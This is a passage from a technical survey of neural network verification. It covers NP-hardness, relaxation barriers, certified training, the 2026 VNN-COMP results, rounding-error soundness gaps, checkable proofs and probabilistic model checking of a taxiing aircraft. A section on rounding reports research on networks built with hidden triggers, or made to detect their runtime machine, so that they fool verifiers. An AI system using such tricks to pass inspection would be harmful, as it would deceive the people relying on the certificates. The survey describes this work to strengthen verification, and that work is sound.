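If every input is 0 or 1, a clause unit equals 1 when its clause is false and 0 when it is true. So y1 reaches 1 only when every clause is true. For example, at (1, 0, 0) both units are 0 and y1 is 1, while at (1, 1, 0) the second clause is false and y1 is 0.

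The condition y2 ≤ 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1, because each term of y2 is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Without this condition, setting every input to one half would make all the clause units 0, whatever the formula. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks could also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

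NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. The SAT ReLU formulas have between 2 and 100 variables, and four tools in the 2026 verification competition gave the correct answer on all 100 networks.

### What better enclosures recover

Incomplete verifiers avoid the exponential search by accepting looser bounds. The worked example in the previous section ended with an upper bound of 7 on a score whose true maximum is 6, and a better choice of lines would not have lowered that bound. Even the tightest triangles around each inner ReLU allow z1 = 1 and z2 = 2 at the input (1, −1), which gives z1 + 3·z2 = 7. Every method that encloses the ReLUs one at a time must allow this combination, although the network never produces it.

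In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) computed the best bounds that methods of this kind can reach. These bounds closed little of the gap between the existing fast verifiers and the strongest attacks.

A verifier can get past the barrier by enclosing several neurons together. In the example, where z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), one joint inequality can cover both neurons:

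```
z1 + z2 <= x1 + 1

z1 + 3*z2 = (z1 + z2) + 2*z2
         <= (x1 + 1) + (x1 - x2 + 2)
          = 2*x1 - x2 + 3
largest at (1, -1):  2 + 1 + 3 = 6
```

The joint inequality holds because z1 + z2 is a convex function of the inputs and equals x1 + 1 at all four corners of the square. This inequality gives the exact maximum without splitting. But a layer of a thousand neurons has about half a million pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous, so the verifier must use heuristics to choose which groups to bound jointly. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which extends CROWN, both splits ReLUs by branch and bound and adds inequalities, known as cutting planes, to tighten the bounds.

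Interval analysis has stricter limits. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The same researchers had earlier proved, in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), that any continuous function can be approximated by a ReLU network on which interval bounds are almost exact. The two results don't conflict, because the earlier theorem allows a small error.

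Precision therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. A network that computes x − x and one that always returns 0 implement the same function, but intervals are exact only on the second. The tool ReluSplitter uses this effect to create harder tests by rewriting a network into one with the same outputs but more unstable ReLUs. On a benchmark built this way, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 instances, while the abstract-interpretation tool PyRAT settled 94 and n2v, a new tool, settled 33.

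### Certified training

Developers can also use the effect in the other direction and train networks that are easy to verify. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of error, on the training images. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation ball, which a cheap method such as interval analysis supplies. Because interval bounds are loose, training on them alone tends to cost accuracy. The method MTL-IBP therefore mixes two quantities:

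(1 − w)·(loss at an adversarial example) + w·(interval bound on the loss)

The worst loss in the ball is at least the loss on the adversarial example and at most the interval bound. The weight w sets the balance between these two values.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used MTL-IBP to train six convolutional networks that he describes as state of the art. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of images the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which it is also provably robust. A radius of 8/255 allows every colour value to change by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

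| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

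CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The better network classifies 57.19% of the images correctly without a perturbation, and has a robustness proof at 8/255 for 35.49%. Better verifiers would hardly raise the second figure, because timeouts account for at most 1.34 of the 21.7 percentage points between the two. For the rest, the verifier found adversarial examples, which show that the network is not robust on those images.

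At 2/255, the verifier times out too often to show which network is more robust. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrow one, but more than twice as many timeouts. If all the timed-out images were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would rise from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the narrow network's would rise to only 72.62%. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out, and these took almost 35 days of computation without producing a verdict.

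Each proof covers the ball around one test image. For a new photograph, a developer can run the verifier again or treat the certified accuracy of 35.49% as an estimate of the chance that a proof would succeed. That estimate is reliable only if the new photographs resemble the test set.

### What the competition results measure

The broadest comparison of verifiers is the annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won that year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, and again in 2026, against 12 other tools.

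The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. That rate applies to these benchmarks and is not an estimate of the chance that a verifier can handle a network in use.

One reason is that the participants helped choose the benchmarks. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of them voted for it. Another is that a single benchmark, sentence classification, supplies 1,080 instances, almost a third of the total, and its networks have one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Much of the list is also now easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline, settled 1,551 instances, or 46%, by running a standard attack and then computing CROWN bounds without any splitting.

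Selecting images can also make a benchmark harder. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN bounds can already verify, so their results understate how often a verifier would succeed on an arbitrary test image. The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
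| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified training | Not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

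The ACAS Xu row shows progress. In 2017, some of these proofs took days or did not finish. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties let only a single pixel change. When few pixels change, or all of them change very little, the inputs to most ReLUs keep the same sign across all the allowed images, so those ReLUs need no approximation. A benchmark of image generators includes networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 instances. Another benchmark allows only a tiny perturbation, in which a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

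The transformers have roughly 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN still failed on 77 of 200 instances. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies computed values by each other, whereas a convolution multiplies them only by fixed weights. Each product of computed values needs its own approximation, and so does the softmax in the attention mechanism. The benchmark's designers had already made the task easier by using only two or three layers, keeping the radius at 1/255, and replacing layer normalisation, which divides by a computed quantity, with batch normalisation, which is an affine map in a trained network. The resulting networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

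Research on larger transformers has started. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen, from the group behind NeuralSAT, work towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. The competition had no benchmark with such a language model. Its sentence classifiers are small networks that take 30 numbers output by a language model, and the verifier analyses only the classifier.

### Rounding

These results would still be of little use if the proofs were wrong. One source of error is floating-point rounding, which can make a result depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number that the format can store is 16,777,218. Consider a unit that computes

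16,777,216 + x − 16,777,216.

On real numbers, the unit returns x because the two large numbers in its formula cancel. A computer that works from left to right returns 0 for every x between 0 and 1, while one that cancels the large numbers first returns x. The claim that the unit returns at least 0.5 whenever x lies between 0.5 and 1 is true of the formula but false in every run of the left-to-right program.

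Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculations. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found adversarial images inside balls that a complete verifier had declared safe. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network with a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and rounding kept the verifier from detecting the trigger.

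A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the range between them always contains the exact real-number result. PyRAT's developers claim this guarantee only for computations on ordinary processors, but in 2026 they also used graphics processors to handle large networks.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even careful rounding is not enough, because it makes the proof valid for the network's formula but not necessarily for the program that runs it. The unit above shows how this can happen. A verifier that cancels the large numbers first bounds the output between 0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct for the formula but exclude the 0 that the left-to-right program returns. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of operations on the machine where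 they run and behave differently there. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

How much rounding errors matter depends on who supplies the network. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights like those in the example, and rounding errors in a trained network are usually tiny, so they affect only properties that hold by a very small margin. The attack is a practical concern if the supplier wants a bad network to pass inspection, and a certificate that assumes exact real arithmetic does not rule it out.

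The competition's organisers faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted inputs that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance. This enlarged the set of allowed inputs, so one tool could prove a property while another found a "counterexample" just outside the original set, and both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the precondition exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of standard software and check the output against the property. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that reported a proof.

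Contradictory answers can both earn points. In an extended-track benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and two other tools each received credit for 17 counterexamples. The benchmark has 50 instances, so on at least one of them α,β-CROWN received credit for a proof and another tool for a counterexample. The tolerance rule probably explains this. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in such borderline cases depends on the software that runs the network.

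### Incorrect results

Verifiers are also complicated programs with ordinary bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The regular track in 2026 produced the following results.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
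| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column combines serious and minor errors. A false proof could lead someone to deploy an unsafe network, whereas a tool that finds a violation but saves the counterexample incorrectly has made a clerical mistake. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. For most other tools, the published totals don't distinguish between these kinds of error.

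A zero in the column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers normally learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but the competition credited 204 of them as proofs. On two benchmarks, SobolBox matched the best tools on every instance.

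The competition data can't show whether ACT's result on the vision transformers is a breakthrough or an undetected error. ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT proved 35 properties on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and all ten of ACT's incorrect results came from other benchmarks.

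Benchmarks with known answers address this weakness. The formulas behind SAT ReLU include 50 with a solution and 50 without, and the designer knows which are which. All 14 of SuperSimple's incorrect results were on this benchmark, as was CORA's only one. On the 60 instances of SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results and α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, gave its only one. α,β-CROWN also found 45 of the hidden counterexamples, while SuperSimple's standard attack found none.

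Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. It had no incorrect results on either benchmark or on any other in the regular track, but 3,373 correct or inconclusive answers in such tests do not prove that it is sound.

### Proofs that another program can check

Users don't have to trust a verifier blindly if it supplies evidence that others can check, such as the counterexample it returns when a property fails. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends this to properties that hold, using a version of the verifier Marabou that produces a proof a much simpler program can check.

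They illustrate it with a network that computes v1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and then y = ReLU(−2·v1). The input x1 lies between 2 and 3, and x2 lies between −1 and 1. The claim is that y never falls between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof has the shape of a tree, with one branch for each case that the verifier considered:

```
Case 1: x1 - x2 <= 0
  But x1 - x2 is at least 2 - 1 = 1.           Contradiction.

Case 2: x1 - x2 >= 0  and  -2*v1 <= 0
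  Then y = 0, but y should be at least 0.25.   Contradiction.

Case 3: x1 - x2 >= 0  and  -2*v1 >= 0
  Then -2*v1 = -2*x1 + 2*x2 <= -4 + 2 = -2.    Contradiction.
```

In larger networks, the contradictions are harder to see, and the proof records them as lists of numbers. A classical result, Farkas' lemma, guarantees that this is possible. If a set of linear equations has no solution within given limits on the variables, some weighted sum of the equations is impossible within those limits. For case 3, the proof stores the weights −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0 for the five equations of the problem. Their weighted sum is

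−2·x1 + 2·x2 − t = 0,

where t is the input to the second ReLU. In this case t is at least 0, so the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 and can't be 0.

The checker confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query, that the branches at every split cover both states of a ReLU, and that the weights at the end of every branch lead to a contradiction. It needs only addition, multiplication and comparison, because the verifier has already done the hard part, which is finding the weights.

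Verifiers also tighten bounds as they run. Some of these steps rely on the ReLU and can't be written as a weighted sum, so the proof stores them as lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a lemma as a pair of bounds, one known and one learned. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 0, its output is also at most 0. The checker accepts a lemma only if it follows from a rule on a list fixed in advance.

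Isac and colleagues tried the method on 180 queries about ACAS Xu. Marabou reported that the property holds for 113 of them, and writing the proofs added 5.7% to its running time on average. The proofs had over 1.46 million branches, of which 77 failed the check, and 97 of the 113 proofs had no failures. The researchers gave the 77 failed branches to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed every one of them in less than 20 seconds. So Marabou's verdicts were right, although some of its proofs contained errors, probably because of rounding.

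The low overhead doesn't reflect the fact that the researchers had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. Proofs can also become very large, because they grow with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of ReLUs. A general method for writing short proofs would show that NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and this would resolve a famous open problem in complexity theory.

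Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose to save space by proving the property for a smaller network. Their method merges neurons with similar ranges and replaces them with an interval that covers the error. One part of the full proof shows that the smaller network satisfies the property, and the other shows that its possible outputs include those of the original. They left the evaluation to later work.

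The checker is also a program that could be wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors are possible again. Researchers have also written a checker in Imandra, a language that supports exact calculation and formal proofs about the checker itself. *PICID* (2025) identifies only one formally verified checker for such proofs, and that checker doesn't support basic optimisations, which restricts it to small networks. The paper's tool instead writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so that existing checkers can read them.

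The competition does not yet require any of this from participants. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring tools to supply proofs for the properties they report as true.

A checked proof removes the need to trust the search, but other assumptions remain. In the experiments by Isac and colleagues, Marabou simplified each query before recording the proof, so the checker could miss a bug in that step. Someone also has to confirm that the network in the query has the same weights and input preparation as the one in use. The proof also assumes exact real-number arithmetic, whereas the running program rounds. For the unit that adds and subtracts 16,777,216, a flawless checker would accept a correct proof that the output is at least 0.5, but the left-to-right program would still return 0.

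## Probabilistic guarantees and probabilistic model checking

A certificate covers every input in the stated set, including inputs that almost never occur. This requirement is too strict for some systems. Gaussian sensor noise is unbounded, so a set that contains every possible reading also contains absurd ones, and few networks have a useful property on all of them. Engineers may also accept that a camera system misreads some images, as long as the vehicle recovers from most of the errors. They then want a probability instead of a yes or no. The meaning of "the property holds with probability 0.99" depends on what is random.

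### What is random

Randomness can come from the input. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, ask whether

P(f(X) ∈ Y) ≥ η,

where f is the network, X is an input drawn from a known distribution, Y is the set of acceptable outputs and η is the required probability. The left side is the share of inputs, weighted by how likely they are, on which the output is acceptable. In the small network from the earlier sections, the false claim that y1 never exceeds 5.9 holds with probability 5,759/5,760 if inputs are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1. An attacker who can choose the input needs only one violation, so this high probability offers no protection against attack.

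A defender can also add noise on purpose, a technique known as randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave it an exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common class. If the top class has probability p under the noise, and p is more than one half, the smoothed system returns the same class for every image within Euclidean distance

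σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 · 2.33 = 1.16. Although p is a probability, the conclusion holds for every image in the ball. It applies to the smoothed system and not to the original network. The argument never looks inside the network, so it works at sizes that defeat most verifiers. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. That radius is enough to change one colour value by half its range.

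Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a random sample of noisy copies. Suppose 1,000 copies all receive the same class. If p were below 0.9931, the chance of this result would be less than 0.1%, so the defender can state with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9931. Confidence here means that the procedure sets the lower bound too high in at most 0.1% of runs. At this confidence level, the certified radius can't exceed 2.46σ with 1,000 copies or 3.81σ with 100,000.

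Random testing supports statements of the same form. If a thousand random inputs produce no violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 0.3%. Wang and Tsiotras contrast sampling methods, which work for any network but need more samples for higher confidence, with analytical methods, which determine with certainty whether the inequality holds for a given distribution of X.

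Training a Bayesian neural network produces a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, to reflect the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. Suppose the weight 3 in the small network's formula y1 = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2) becomes a normal random variable w with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.2. The largest value of y1 on the square is 2w, as long as w is at least 1. The property y1 ≤ 6.5 therefore holds for all inputs when w is at most 3.25, which has probability 0.89. This probability describes uncertainty about the weights, not the share of inputs that satisfy the property.

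A system that acts over time can behave differently from run to run. Probabilistic model checking uses a model of the system to compute the probability that something goes wrong during a run.

### Bounding the chance of a violation under input noise

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, bound the probability of a violation when the input has Gaussian noise. Their method cuts the input space into boxes and uses CROWN bounds to sort them. A box is safe if every input in it meets the property, unsafe if every input violates it, and otherwise undecided. A simple formula gives the probability that a Gaussian input lands in a given box. The boxes don't overlap, so

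total probability of safe boxes ≤ P(property holds) ≤ 1 − total probability of unsafe boxes.

The method repeatedly splits the undecided box with the highest probability. To choose the cuts, it samples inputs in the box, favouring those whose outputs lie near the border between safe and unsafe. It then fits a regression tree, a simple model that predicts by comparing one variable at a time with a threshold. Each comparison defines a cut. The samples only guide the cutting, and the proofs come from CROWN, so an unlucky sample makes the method slower and less precise but not unsound.

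Li and colleagues tested the method on nine ACAS Xu networks against ProbStar, an earlier tool that works only for ReLU networks. Here are the results for four of them, with computation in parallel:

| Network | Li and colleagues: bounds | Time | ProbStar: bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.985 to 1.000 | 47 s | 0.934 to 0.997 | 316 s |
| 3-1 | 0.923 to 0.972 | 190 s | 0.914 to 0.970 | 274 s |
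| 3-7 | 0.924 to 1.000 | 386 s | 0.912 to 0.998 | 465 s |
| 5-3 | 0.973 to 1.000 | 81 s | 0.954 to 1.000 | 145 s |

Across the nine networks, the gap between the new method's lower and upper bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.076 and was always narrower than ProbStar's, but ProbStar's upper bound was lower on eight of the nine. If both tools are right about network 1-6, combining their bounds puts the probability of a violation between 0.28% and 1.53%, a narrower range than either tool gave alone. A basic branch-and-bound method ran out of time after two hours on every network.

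These figures can't be compared with the 2017 results for the same networks. Li and colleagues call their requirement property 2 but describe it as a ban on choosing "clear of conflict", whereas the original property 2 says that "clear of conflict" must not be the worst advisory.

For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. A gap of 0.65 leaves the probability almost unknown. Li and colleagues name two weaknesses: most of the running time depends on CROWN, and the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

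Wang and Tsiotras avoid cutting the input space and split on the signs of ReLU inputs, as branch and bound does for certificates. For the small network, the first split would be

P(safe) = P(safe and x1 + x2 ≥ 0) + P(safe and x1 + x2 < 0).

The method bounds each part with linear formulas and keeps splitting until the total shows whether P(safe) reaches η. It is provably sound and complete for ReLU networks, and it reportedly outperforms earlier methods when the network has a medium or large number of inputs. For distributions other than the Gaussian, the method can use sampling to calculate each part, but the result then holds only with some confidence.

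### Markov chains and decision processes

All of these methods analyze one input at a time. For a vehicle, the timing of errors also matters, because two in a row may be much worse than two an hour apart.

A Markov chain describes a system that moves between states at random. It has a finite set of states, an initial state, and a probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′ in one step. The probabilities out of any state sum to 1. The next step depends only on the current state, so the modeller has to include any relevant history in the state. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

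For example, a vehicle following a line might drift with probability 0.05 at each step when it is centred. Once it has drifted, its camera system misreads its position with probability 0.1. If that happens, the vehicle leaves the track. Otherwise, it returns to the centre.

| From | To centred | To drifted | To off the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Drifted | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
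| Off the track | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain: in some states several actions are available, each with its own list of probabilities. A scheduler is a rule that picks an action in every state, and fixing one turns the process back into a Markov chain. The choices can stand for a controller's decisions or for things the modeller doesn't want to assign probabilities to, such as the weather. The probability of failure can depend on the scheduler, so the analysis gives its highest and lowest values over all schedulers.

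### PCTL, the recursive equations and PRISM

Hansson and Jonsson introduced a language for questions about such models in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994). The language, probabilistic computation tree logic or PCTL, has formulas about states and formulas about paths:

```
state formula:  φ ::= true | label | not φ | φ and φ | P~p [ψ]
path formula:   ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U<=k φ
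```

X φ means that φ is true in the next state. φ1 U φ2 means that φ2 eventually becomes true and φ1 is true until then, and U<=k adds a limit of k steps. The symbol ~ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >, so P~p [ψ] compares the probability of the paths that satisfy ψ with the number p. A common abbreviation is F φ ("eventually φ"), which stands for true U φ. The formula

P<0.01 [F<=3 off]

therefore states that the probability of leaving the track within three steps is below 1%. Writing P=? in front of the brackets asks for the probability itself.

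To compute it, let x(s, k) be the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps from state s. Then

```
x(s, k)   = 1                                if s is bad
x(s, 0)   = 0                                if s is not bad
x(s, k+1) = sum over s' of P(s,s')*x(s',k)   if s is not bad
```

The last line holds because the system first moves to some s′ and then has k steps left. For the vehicle, write C(k) for the probability from the centre and D(k) for the probability after a drift:

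```
C(k+1) = 0.95*C(k) + 0.05*D(k)
D(k+1) = 0.9*C(k) + 0.1

C(0) = 0                             D(0) = 0
C(1) = 0                             D(1) = 0.1
C(2) = 0.05*0.1 = 0.005              D(2) = 0.1
C(3) = 0.95*0.005 + 0.05*0.1 = 0.00975
```

The chance of leaving the track within three steps is 0.00975, so the 1% requirement holds. If the true misreading rate is 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.0195 and the requirement fails. The calculation is exact in both cases, but the misreading rate is an estimate. If an engineer found 10 misreadings in 100 test images, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.049 to 0.176. Rates in that interval give a chance of leaving the track between 0.0048 and 0.0172, so the data are not enough to determine whether the requirement holds.

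Without a step limit, the probability x(s) satisfies

x(s) = sum over s′ of P(s, s′)·x(s′)

for every state that is not bad, with x(s) = 1 for bad states and x(s) = 0 for states that can't reach one. For the vehicle, the solution is 1, because a vehicle that runs for ever will eventually leave the track. It takes 210 steps on average, and the chance of leaving within 100 steps is about 38%. A small probability therefore means little unless the time limit comes with it.

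In a decision process, the sum depends on the action, so the equations take the maximum over actions for the worst case and the minimum for the best. Suppose the misreading rate is 0.1 in daylight and 0.2 in the dark, and the modeller treats the light as a choice. The probability of leaving within three steps then lies between 0.00975 and 0.0195 for every sequence of light and dark.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2011) describe a widely used tool for these calculations in *PRISM 4.0*. The user writes the model as commands, each with a condition and a list of weighted updates. The vehicle takes three lines:

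```
[] s=0 -> 0.95:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=1);
[] s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=0)  + 0.1:(s'=2);
[] s=2 -> 1:(s'=2);
```

PRISM builds the chain and solves the equations for a given PCTL formula.

A feed-forward network has no states or transitions of its own. To use a model checker, engineers either make the network one component of a larger model, such as a vehicle with a controller, or extract a Markov chain that describes how the network produces its outputs.

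### Replacing a camera and a network with a table

Boeing developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A camera takes a picture, and a network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer, which changes the next picture. TaxiNet has 24 layers, five of them convolutional, and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels.

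Proving anything about this loop directly would require a mathematical description of every picture the camera might take. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, called a perception abstraction. For each true state, the table gives the chance of each reading. The table's size depends on the number of states and readings, so a network with a billion parameters would need no larger a table than a small network.

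They divided the position into five ranges and the heading into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings. Counting the readings for each true state gives a confusion matrix, and dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities. This is the matrix for the heading:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
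| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

TaxiNet gave the right range for 70% of headings and 62% of positions. When the aircraft was far to the left, TaxiNet gave the right position for only a quarter of the images and placed the aircraft on the centre line in 38%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how such errors affect the aircraft, because the controller can correct some of them at the next step.

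The full model combines the table with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement. From the centre line with a straight heading, the aircraft continues straight with probability 0.61, turns left with 0.12 and turns right with 0.27. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM to compute the probabilities that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway, by moving more than 8 metres from the line, and that it turns more than 35 degrees. Both queries have the form P=? [F error], with a limit on the number of steps built into the model. For the first three moves, the recursive equations with the published probabilities give a 0.91% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 1.71% chance of turning too far.

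Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, which checks each image before the controller uses TaxiNet's estimate. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they looked for patterns in the values of TaxiNet's last hidden layers that occurred only when the estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces one of these patterns, the guard rejects it and the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts. A fast enough check for local robustness could do the same job, and the certificates from earlier sections would then be used inside a working system.

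The guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. On these, accuracy rose to 76% for heading and 66% for position. With the new table, the chance of leaving the taxiway in the first three moves fell from 0.91% to 0.40%, and the chance of turning too far fell from 1.71% to 0.76%. The probability of an abort is very small in the model, but only because the model treats each new image as an independent draw. Glare that causes the first rejection will probably cause the second.

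The probabilities in the table are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool, FACT, to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the final answer. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for a model with a limit of 30 steps, but FACT could not finish within two hours for any limit above four. To reach four, they had to leave out every transition that never appeared in the data, though such transitions may still be possible. For example, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as right, but this still allows an error rate of up to 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that neural network verifiers could prove some of these errors impossible.

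Their result is therefore a probability for a simplified aircraft. It assumes that the test images are drawn independently from the conditions the aircraft will meet and that these conditions never change.

### The same aircraft in bright and dark conditions

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested what happens when conditions change. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and built a table for each group. Heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones.

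They then modelled a scenario as 20 steps in one kind of light. For every starting state, the analysis computes the chance of an error during the scenario and the chance of ending in each of the other states. This is done only once, because matrix multiplication can then combine scenarios without a new model for the whole journey. The following results are for 40 steps, starting centred and straight with probability at least 0.9.

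| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Worst-case chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed images | Mixed images | 30.7% |

PRISM's calculation is equally exact in every row, but the last row uses a single table for all the images, as the earlier study did. This models an aircraft for which the light changes at random at every step. The resulting 30.7% is ten times too high for a journey in bright light and far too low for one in the dark.

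Often nobody knows the order of the scenarios in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition on the starting state with two features: from any start that meets the condition, each scenario has at most a probability ε of error, and if no error occurs, the condition still holds at the end. The chance of an error in k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

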